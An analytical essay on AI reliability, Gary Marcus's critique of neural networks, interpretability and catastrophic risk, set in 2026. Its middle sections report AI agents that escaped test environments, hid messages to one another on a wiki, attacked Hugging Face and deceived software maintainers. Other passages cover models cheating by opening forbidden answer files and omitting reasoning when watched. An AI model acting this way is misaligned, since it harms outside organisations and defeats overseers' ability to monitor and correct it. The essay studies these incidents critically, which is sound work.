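Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models predicted their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, which is what someone with time to check only a few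 answers needs to know.

Agents' accuracy rose substantially, which these results don't reflect because the researchers designed their measures to be separate from accuracy. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in four attempts out of five, its consistency score has fallen from 1 to 0.36, yet any customer would prefer the new agent. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and a guard like the one in the shop example could stop some of them.

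The study supports a narrower claim than Marcus's: more capable agents don't automatically become equally dependable. It covers only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and doesn't include the models of late 2026. An LLM judged the violations. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an early user of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 writes that the model's weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". But this is one person's impression from some difficult projects, which would probably not have revealed a fault that appears once in ten thousand requests.

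Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring agents to be more reliable when people supervise them less. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work but unacceptable in a customer service department where nobody does. The programmer catches some of the agent's errors. When a company turns an assistant into an agent that works alone, a larger share of its errors goes uncaught, so the expected harm can rise even though the model is the same.

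### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Another way to catch errors is to ask the same question several times. Suppose an LLM gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, at random. If we ask three times and take the majority answer, it will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the LLM has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again doesn't help.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They split it into two parts:

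error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the error that comes from variance is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming, and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times.

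The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were more erratic than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Averaging many answers reduced the variance, as expected, and left the bias unchanged. An agent often can't average over attempts, because it can't take back an email or a payment and try again.

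Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI may cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is close to Marcus's view, but there are reasons for caution. The measure is a proportion, so it can rise while the total number of errors falls. The models date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. They also warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective. A better model would then pursue that objective more successfully.

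### Marcus's view of the risk since 2023

In March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* introduced the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He argued that power, which usually comes from access, matters more than intelligence, since one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. His main examples were criminals and terrorists who use LLMs for fraud and propaganda. He called LLMs a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be harder to control, a phrase he repeated in 2025. In June 2023, he told an interviewer that he wasn't very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough (Taipei Times (2023)).

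In July 2025, Marcus's *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at "maybe 3%", after he had said in May that it was very low. He was responding to events at Elon Musk's company xAI, not to a leap in machine intelligence. xAI had released a model called Grok 4 and couldn't stop it from producing antisemitic and violent text, while Musk said he had come to terms with the possibility that AI would turn out badly. Marcus imagined a reckless owner putting AI like this into a worldwide fleet of robots, which would make it "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)".

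*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's warning, calls for a public boycott. It rates p(doom) as low but "p(dystopia)" as high, citing AI-designed pathogens, wars escalated by disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. It argues that current machines are too unreliable, not too smart, and that developers should pause until they can make them trustworthy.

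Later that month, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he asked for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. In October he called for a recall of open-ended agents with internet access, which he compared to cars with defective brakes (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026)).

Marcus's post of 24 November, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), responds to an Axios report that many employees at the two companies thought their unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. He replied that "powerful" is vague and that what matters is whether people can control the models and whether the models can roam the internet. He wanted the companies to withdraw internet agents voluntarily and to release no model that their own staff disagreed about. If they refused, he wanted the government to step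 in. He also repeated his call for independent scientific panels to review AI models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines.

His diagnosis has hardly changed since 2023, but he now asks for much more. An advantage of a recall is that it doesn't require settling whether LLMs can reason or when AGI will arrive. It would reduce the number of uses and the damage an error can do, regardless of the error rate.

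Marcus's longer-term remedy is less convincing. He wants developers to "make determinism the central mission", and points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. But a route planner can't do much except suggest routes, so its good record may owe more to limited access than to determinism. A deterministic program can also be wrong every time. The refund guard with the mistyped "or" would make the same wrong payments every day. Rabanser and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness from the models where they could, but the agents still varied between attempts. Even an LLM that always gave the same answer to the same words might act differently if a customer reworded the request. Marcus needs behaviour that people can predict for requests nobody has tried, which is much harder to achieve than repeatability.

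One reader of the November post suggested that companies add checks to the harness and keep selling the agents, which is milder than a recall. This is the same idea as the refund guard, and it works only if the agent can't get around the checks.

### What agents reached in 2026

In July 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had got around the restrictions placed on them during a test. The company was running about 1,200 agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and they weren't supposed to communicate with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, some of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents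 took over some of the company's own infrastructure.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* compares the Hugging Face attack with others that became public over the next few weeks. In some of these, the agents didn't have to escape because their testers had given them internet access. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, did so by mistake, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so on purpose.

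| Who ran the test | What the agents reached | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers | A break-in that lasted several days |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own infrastructure | More than one attack on its internal networks |
| Irregular, testing Anthropic's models | The live systems of three organisations | Unauthorised access |
| Irregular, testing an OpenAI model | A real website | The agent gained the ability to operate the site |
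| AISI, testing models from both companies | An open-source software project | An attempt to add harmful code and deceive the people who maintain the project |

These accounts describe break-ins and deception, but they don't mention injuries or quantify financial losses. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The incidents suggest that a large share of such errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Transformer reports that detecting the behaviour took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some. CBS News reports that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for one another on an obscure German wiki since May, and that researchers found about 18,000 of these messages only around September.

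On 26 September, Axios reported at least tens of thousands of incidents involving agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Marcus asked about the rest. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents ran, because tens of thousands in a billion runs would be a very low rate. It is also a count of incidents, not of harm. But companies can take months to notice what their agents did, so the lack of known harm in most cases is only weak reassurance.

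The incidents in the table also show a gap in Marcus's proposals. They happened during tests, so removing agents from the market wouldn't have prevented them. A review panel that examined models only before release might also have acted too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the Hugging Face attack shows the need to evaluate and regulate models that companies use internally. A recall is aimed at the danger that would arise later, when ordinary customers have equally capable agents. The versions on sale have safeguards that the tested versions lacked, although Transformer notes that some customers can get models without them.

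### Bad software or capable agents

People draw opposite lessons from these events. Marcus writes that the "rogue AI" of the headlines is "really just bad software" (*Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?* (2026)). Others see a warning about what AI can now do. One of the outside investigators, giving her own view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

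Much of what happened looks like the result of bad software and careless companies. Irregular made an ordinary configuration error, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents quickly. Marcus had warned for years that companies were giving agents too much access. But the August 2025 warning he now cites was about a different danger, that people could lose money or data when attackers exploit the agents they use. By his own account, he still thought in May 2025 that AI malice was unlikely any time soon.

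Unreliability alone explains the Hugging Face attack less well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes it as a coordinated hack over several days. An agent that makes an uncorrected mistake in every hundred steps would rarely complete an operation that long, so these agents must have recovered from many mistakes, alone or with each other's help.

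A group of unreliable agents can be a very reliable attacker. If 700 agents each had a 1% chance of breaking in, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. But the size of the group doesn't explain why so many of the agents pursued the same target. Random errors would have sent them in different directions, so the attack looks more like bias than variance, in the terms that Hägele and colleagues use.

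The agents' messages are also evidence that they didn't simply misunderstand their limits. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an article in The Korea Times by the economist Daron Acemoglu, quotes a message in which an agent acknowledges that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gives two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it". Marcus wrote in November that such models lack the common sense to refrain from harm. If he is right, the agents lacked that common sense rather than the information that the action was off limits.

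In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra make a more elaborate version of Marcus's argument. They write that a truly general intelligence would step back when a task stopped making sense and ask whether it should continue. LLMs, they argue, can only extend the plot they are in, so the incidents mark "the boundaries of AI's generality". This fits the impossible tasks well, but it comes close to ruling out rogue AI by definition, because doing something terrible would itself show that a system hadn't reflected properly. People sometimes reflect at length and do terrible things anyway. The owners of a server also have the same problem whether or not the agent that broke in could question its instructions.

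The agents' persistence and coordination are easier to understand if we treat the incidents mainly as evidence of capability. The essayist Powell takes this competence seriously, calling such behaviour "competent instrumental strategies", while denying that the agents have intentions of their own. But capability doesn't explain why the agents used their skill this way, since a more capable agent could instead have reported that its task was impossible. We also can't learn much about ordinary work from these tests, because they concerned hacking, and an agent that is good at breaking into servers may still make mistakes when processing refunds.

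Acemoglu suggests that both the skill and its misuse come from training that relentlessly rewards models for user approval, completed tasks and test scores, which produces what he calls "distorted intelligence". A model rewarded only for finishing may learn to cheat when it can't finish honestly. Hägele and colleagues warned about this case, in which a wrong objective makes errors consistent. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

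Nobody has yet confirmed Acemoglu's explanation. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and limited records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. If specific rewards caused the misbehaviour and changing them stops it, Acemoglu is probably right. But if it returns in more capable models despite better rewards, the incidents are a warning about capability.

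The symbolic critique gave little reason to expect an attack like this. According to the strong claim, today's agents lack the structured models needed to keep track of a changing situation, yet these agents kept up a joint operation for days. They had tools, and their messages may have served as a shared memory, so the attack is compatible with the middle claim that networks need programs around them. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that agents without world models will stay too disorganised to be dangerous.

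Marcus never relied on that idea, since he thinks mediocre systems are dangerous enough. But the attack does challenge his 2023 argument that access matters more than intelligence. He usually describes access as something people give to machines, and at Hugging Face the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. The factors in the formula therefore aren't independent, because a more capable agent can increase the damage it can do. More reliable agents aren't always safer either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate in predicting its own success while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. If the agents at OpenAI had been more reliable in this sense, they might have done more harm.

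### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many people who worry about present harm think that warnings about extinction make it worse. They argue that the public and politicians have limited attention, and that concern about a hypothetical superintelligence diverts it from faulty or abusive systems already in use. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by prominent researchers, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Lajoie and Sridhar, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, were among the AI researchers who objected to this focus.

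Marcus also doubts that AI will cause human extinction, but he rejected the distraction argument from the start. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he wrote that it is "not an either/or situation" and that criticising people for choosing the wrong risk helps nobody. He pointed out that we still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. The comparison shows that both problems deserve some effort, but a hospital that spends more on one still has less for the other.

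*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

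These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. They don't settle the argument about institutions, because they measured only what people said after seeing some headlines. A legislature has to choose which bill to debate and a funder has to choose which project to support, so an institution may neglect one problem even when the public cares about both.

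How much the two concerns compete depends on the policy. Acemoglu separates preventing rogue superintelligence from the question of whose interests AI serves, and says they call for different responses. The 2026 incidents fall partly under both, and quicker detection of agents that leave their test environment should appeal equally to people who fear faulty products and people who fear a takeover. Other measures help with only one concern. Checking a city's chatbot for illegal business advice protects shopkeepers but does not prevent a takeover, while a limit on training the largest models would not help a shopkeeper who has already followed such advice.

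## If the critique is wrong

If Marcus is wrong, one possible obstacle to AGI disappears, but a shortage of money, chips or suitable data could still delay it for a long time. That is why the earlier example put the chance of AGI by year t at 0.60 if the critique is wrong, not 1. People who reject the symbolic critique often expect today's leading companies to build AGI within a few years, out of networks that nobody can read, but none of this follows just from the critique being wrong.

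The critique could fail in two ways. A network might learn to manipulate symbols internally, or it might never learn to but call ordinary tools instead, such as a Python interpreter. In the second case, Marcus would be right that a network alone isn't enough, but wrong that today's systems lack something important. The difference also matters for safety, because developers can log the programs a network runs, while operations inside the network leave no readable record.

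### Scores with and without a harness

Test scores are the main evidence that networks are approaching general ability, but many of those scores come from networks combined with other software. The network's contribution is easiest to separate from the software's on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, because ARC Prize tests models both with its minimal harness, which it calls Standard, and with their developers' memory features.

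FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which corrected the set in June 2026 and kept 43 problems. METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

| Test | Software around the network | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
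| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Best model, March 2026: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7%; best model, November: 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's memory features | No earlier score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Unstated | Best model, July 2025, before the correction: about 5% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 97.6% |
| METR's time horizon | Tools and an agent loop | GPT-5, released August 2025: 214 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026: at least 16 hours |

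The two September scores on ARC-AGI-3 belong to the same OpenAI model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the lower one, which cost $26,000 to obtain, and Constantin (2026) compares it with the higher one in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The extra software behind the higher score added 37 points, but it managed the model's memory, while Marcus's critique is about rules and models of the world. Even the lower score isn't quite a score for the network alone, because the Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. A person who solves a puzzle with pencil and paper has the same advantage, and we usually credit the person with the solution.

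Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath means it solved 42 of the 43 problems. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists the figure without test conditions, so it doesn't show whether the network reasoned its way to the answers or used a program to calculate some of them. The difference matters a lot in the dispute about symbols, though hardly at all to someone who wants to know what AI can do.

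METR's figures have become hard to interpret for a different reason. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, testers have to extrapolate, and a few unusual tasks can change the estimate a lot, so "at least 16 hours" could mean 20 hours or 100.

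Results on office work are less impressive. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the company's own figures for a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If all questions were equally hard and the attempts were independent, about 91% of single attempts would succeed (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). That is accurate enough to be useful, but an employer would still have to check the work. So the evidence of 2026 is strong against the idea that networks can't solve unfamiliar problems, but much weaker against Marcus's complaint that they are unreliable.

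### How much AI research AI does

AGI could arrive sooner still if AI did much of the research that improves AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

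Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The blogger Zvi quoted the line in *AI #193* in November. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so Anthropic had a reason to be careful, but companies also use these documents to list every risk they can think of.

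AI doing a quarter of the work would not by itself speed research up much. If AI did 26% of it instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90%. This is only a rough guide, because leading a piece of work isn't the same as doing all of it, and AI may also speed up the work that people lead.

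AI also seems better at carrying out research than at judging it. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" for tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet according to Help Net Security, the agents had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

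Zvi describes a similar weakness on TASTE, Anthropic's test of judgement in AI safety research. When models can't use a shortcut that the test allowed, newer ones do worse than older ones, and some score below chance. He adds that the test's answers may be partly a matter of opinion. If judgement stays the bottleneck, faster engineering will help less than one would expect from the 26%.

### Testing the networks that exist

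If AGI could come within a few years from a network like today's, safety researchers need methods that work on such networks. Proofs can cover a guard or a permission system around a network, but not the network's judgement. To assess that judgement, researchers have to rely on testing the network's behaviour and on interpretability, the study of how it works inside.

Testing is the more mature of the two, but it is an expensive way to rule out rare failures. If a model fails once in N uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is

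(1 − 1/N)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in N uses, a company would need about 3N tests without a failure. For a rate below one in a million, it would need about three million. The tests would also have to resemble real use.

Testers also read a model's chain of thought, the text it generates while working through a problem. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth compares this text to a student's scrap paper. Models can leave things out of it when there are signs that someone is watching, and they increasingly solve problems without writing down the steps.

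A probe avoids this problem by examining the network's internal activity. It is a tiny AI model that recognises the pattern of activity for a concept, such as cheating. Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. On 5 November the AI startup Goodfire presented a way to use them in training. In one experiment, its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded only correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. According to Goodfire, penalising the activity that a probe associates with cheating sharply reduces the cheating.

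The models were about 1/300 the size of the largest ones, and a probe can detect only concepts that researchers have already found. Training against a probe is also risky. The network might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat in a way that the probe doesn't detect, and developers could then no longer rely on the probe to warn them.

### Whether neurons are "already clean"

Researchers would depend less on individual probes if they knew what every part of a network did. The obvious parts to start with are its neurons, which each combine many numbers into one. But in 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in an early LLM interpretable. Many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, from an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

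The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can store three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of values across both:

cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's current value by the matching value in that concept's pattern and adds the results. If the current values are those for cat, the sum is 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so the network can identify the concept as cat. But a researcher who looked only at the first neuron couldn't distinguish car from Tuesday. If networks mix concepts like this on a large scale, people have to separate the concepts before they can interpret the network, usually by training a second model called a sparse autoencoder.

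In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. He says the famous neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's face and the front of a car. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He estimates that in the open LLM Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (he counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately) have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

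The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress, because the figures come from different models and were judged by different standards. In a closer comparison, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata returned to the model from 2023, GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70% of 500 random neurons had one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as one meaning and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

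Other research supports parts of the claim. Months earlier, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that describing what a model is doing takes no more neurons than it takes units of a sparse autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

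The most detailed measurements come from Goodfire itself. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one open model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

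Larger networks may still be harder to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9% of its neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), and the largest needs only 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 286,000 per token, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen, every token would depend partly on about 8,600 neurons that nobody understands.

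Reactions to the essay varied widely. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi collected several from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", while many interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Dean Ball of OpenAI was enthusiastic, but his own essay, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, describes the field as "very far from being solved". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

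Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because we can know what most neurons respond to without knowing what the network computes with them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a common assumption, that a network represents something by adding together one vector, or list of numbers, for each concept involved. Under that assumption, a red cube beside a blue ball would be

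red + cube + blue + ball

A blue cube beside a red ball gives the same sum as a red cube beside a blue ball. A network that can tell the two scenes apart must therefore record which colour belongs to which object. Marcus calls this binding, and a list of concepts doesn't show how the network does it. Even perfect labels for every neuron wouldn't show whether networks manipulate symbols internally, so the October claim doesn't settle Marcus's bet with Yoshua Bengio.

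*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers found brain cells that respond to faces, but needed further experiments, such as stimulating or disabling the cells, to show that these cells help people and animals perceive faces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that networks may also use concepts for which people have no words. Even readable neurons may combine in ways nobody has thought to look for, which is why Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture.

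Neurons are already useful for more limited purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text without training a detector. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. This work used open models, though. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' models, whose designs are secret.

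Interpretability therefore can't yet replace proof. It can give an auditor good reasons to suspect a model is unsafe, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### No time to start again

Marcus expects the readable systems he wants to take a decade or more. If networks reach AGI in three years, those systems can't make the first AGI safer unless everyone waits for them. Guards and permission checks don't have this problem, because engineers can add them to existing products.

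Changing a network's design slightly might also be quick enough. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 after making ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100% were. A company could try something similar in its next LLM. But InceptionV1 only classifies images, so this is weak evidence about a system that can plan a week's work.

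The other way to get more time is to slow down. A month without more capable models gives safety researchers another month to study the present ones, as long as they keep working and competitors slow down too. AI companies did pause several times in 2026:

- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
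- **31 August:** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.
- **By 25 September:** OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India quoted the company's report.
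- **28 September:** Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These delays were short compared with the time the research needs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the news about its predecessor. Tigges and colleagues took almost four weeks just to follow Cammarata's essay with measurements. Two of the pauses also stopped tests, which are part of the work a slowdown should allow time for.

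The companies were reacting to incidents with agents, and people who accept the critique can approve of that. Marcus himself wants a recall. The proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, depend more on rapid progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on their pace, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. According to Zvi, OpenAI has since agreed to at least some form of this, and Amodei has written a second essay about the laws he wants.

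Coordination matters because the leading AI companies are close together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Zvi puts GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind and Google's Gemini 4 Neon four points behind. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, a competitor would probably overtake it, and the world would gain little time.

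Companies that agree on a pace also need a way to measure it. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed using it for this. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. But OpenAI measures perplexity before further training and without a harness, so it would have missed the 37 points that Astra gained from better memory software. If Marcus is right that the programs around a network matter, perplexity could stay within an agreed limit while complete systems became much more capable.

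### Right about networks, wrong about the date

There is also a mixed case, in which networks can't reach AGI alone but can with ordinary tools. A recent mathematical result suggests what such systems might be like. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The work took them six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right.

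Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it far outpaced him. Lean, the proof language with a small symbolic checker, then verified the argument. The result needed both, because a checker can't find such a proof and few mathematicians would trust an unchecked, machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, people still have to check that the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, but a theorem is much shorter than its proof.

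The proof is still hard for anyone to understand. Alpöge admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 200 lines an hour, reading even the short version would take 380 hours.

This is about the most favourable version of the mixed case, because the final check was exact and Claude's reasoning didn't need to be readable. Most work has no exact check. An agent that runs a company's accounts can use a spreadsheet for the sums and a guard for the payment limits, but it relies on the network to judge which invoices look suspicious. As networks improve, people will probably leave more of these judgements to them.

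An agent that depends on tools has one advantage for safety. It has to keep some of its work outside the network, in notes, programs and messages that people can read. Investigators learned a lot from the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged around the attack on Hugging Face. To prevent the next attack, somebody would have to read such messages while the agents are still working, and trust that they reflect what the network is doing.

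## What the track record should change

By late 2026, neural networks had done a good deal that their critics once thought they couldn't do. But whether someone is right about what AI will be able to do is a separate question from whether they are right about how dangerous it is. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe overlook this when they treat the critics' mistakes as a reason to stop listening to all skeptics, including those who doubt the danger.

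### The argument that the risk can wait

Skeptical arguments about catastrophic risk usually have this form:

1. AI won't be able to do X any time soon.
2. A catastrophe would require an AI that can do X.
3. So the risk of catastrophe can wait.

X might be planning over several months, understanding the physical world, or redesigning itself. If both premises are true, AI won't cause a catastrophe soon. But the conclusion also implies that people needn't prepare yet, which is true only if preparing takes less time than they have. If X is ten years away and it takes twelve years to work out how to control a system that can do it, waiting is a mistake even though both premises are true.

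Yann LeCun comes close to making the whole argument. He isn't a symbolic critic, but he agrees with Marcus that LLMs lack a proper understanding of the world. In 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that there should first be "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. He pointed out that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning.

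LeCun hasn't changed his conclusion since. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also gave two reasons that don't depend on the limits of today's models. He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear, and that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The second reason is reassuring only if somebody sets those standards and makes companies follow them.

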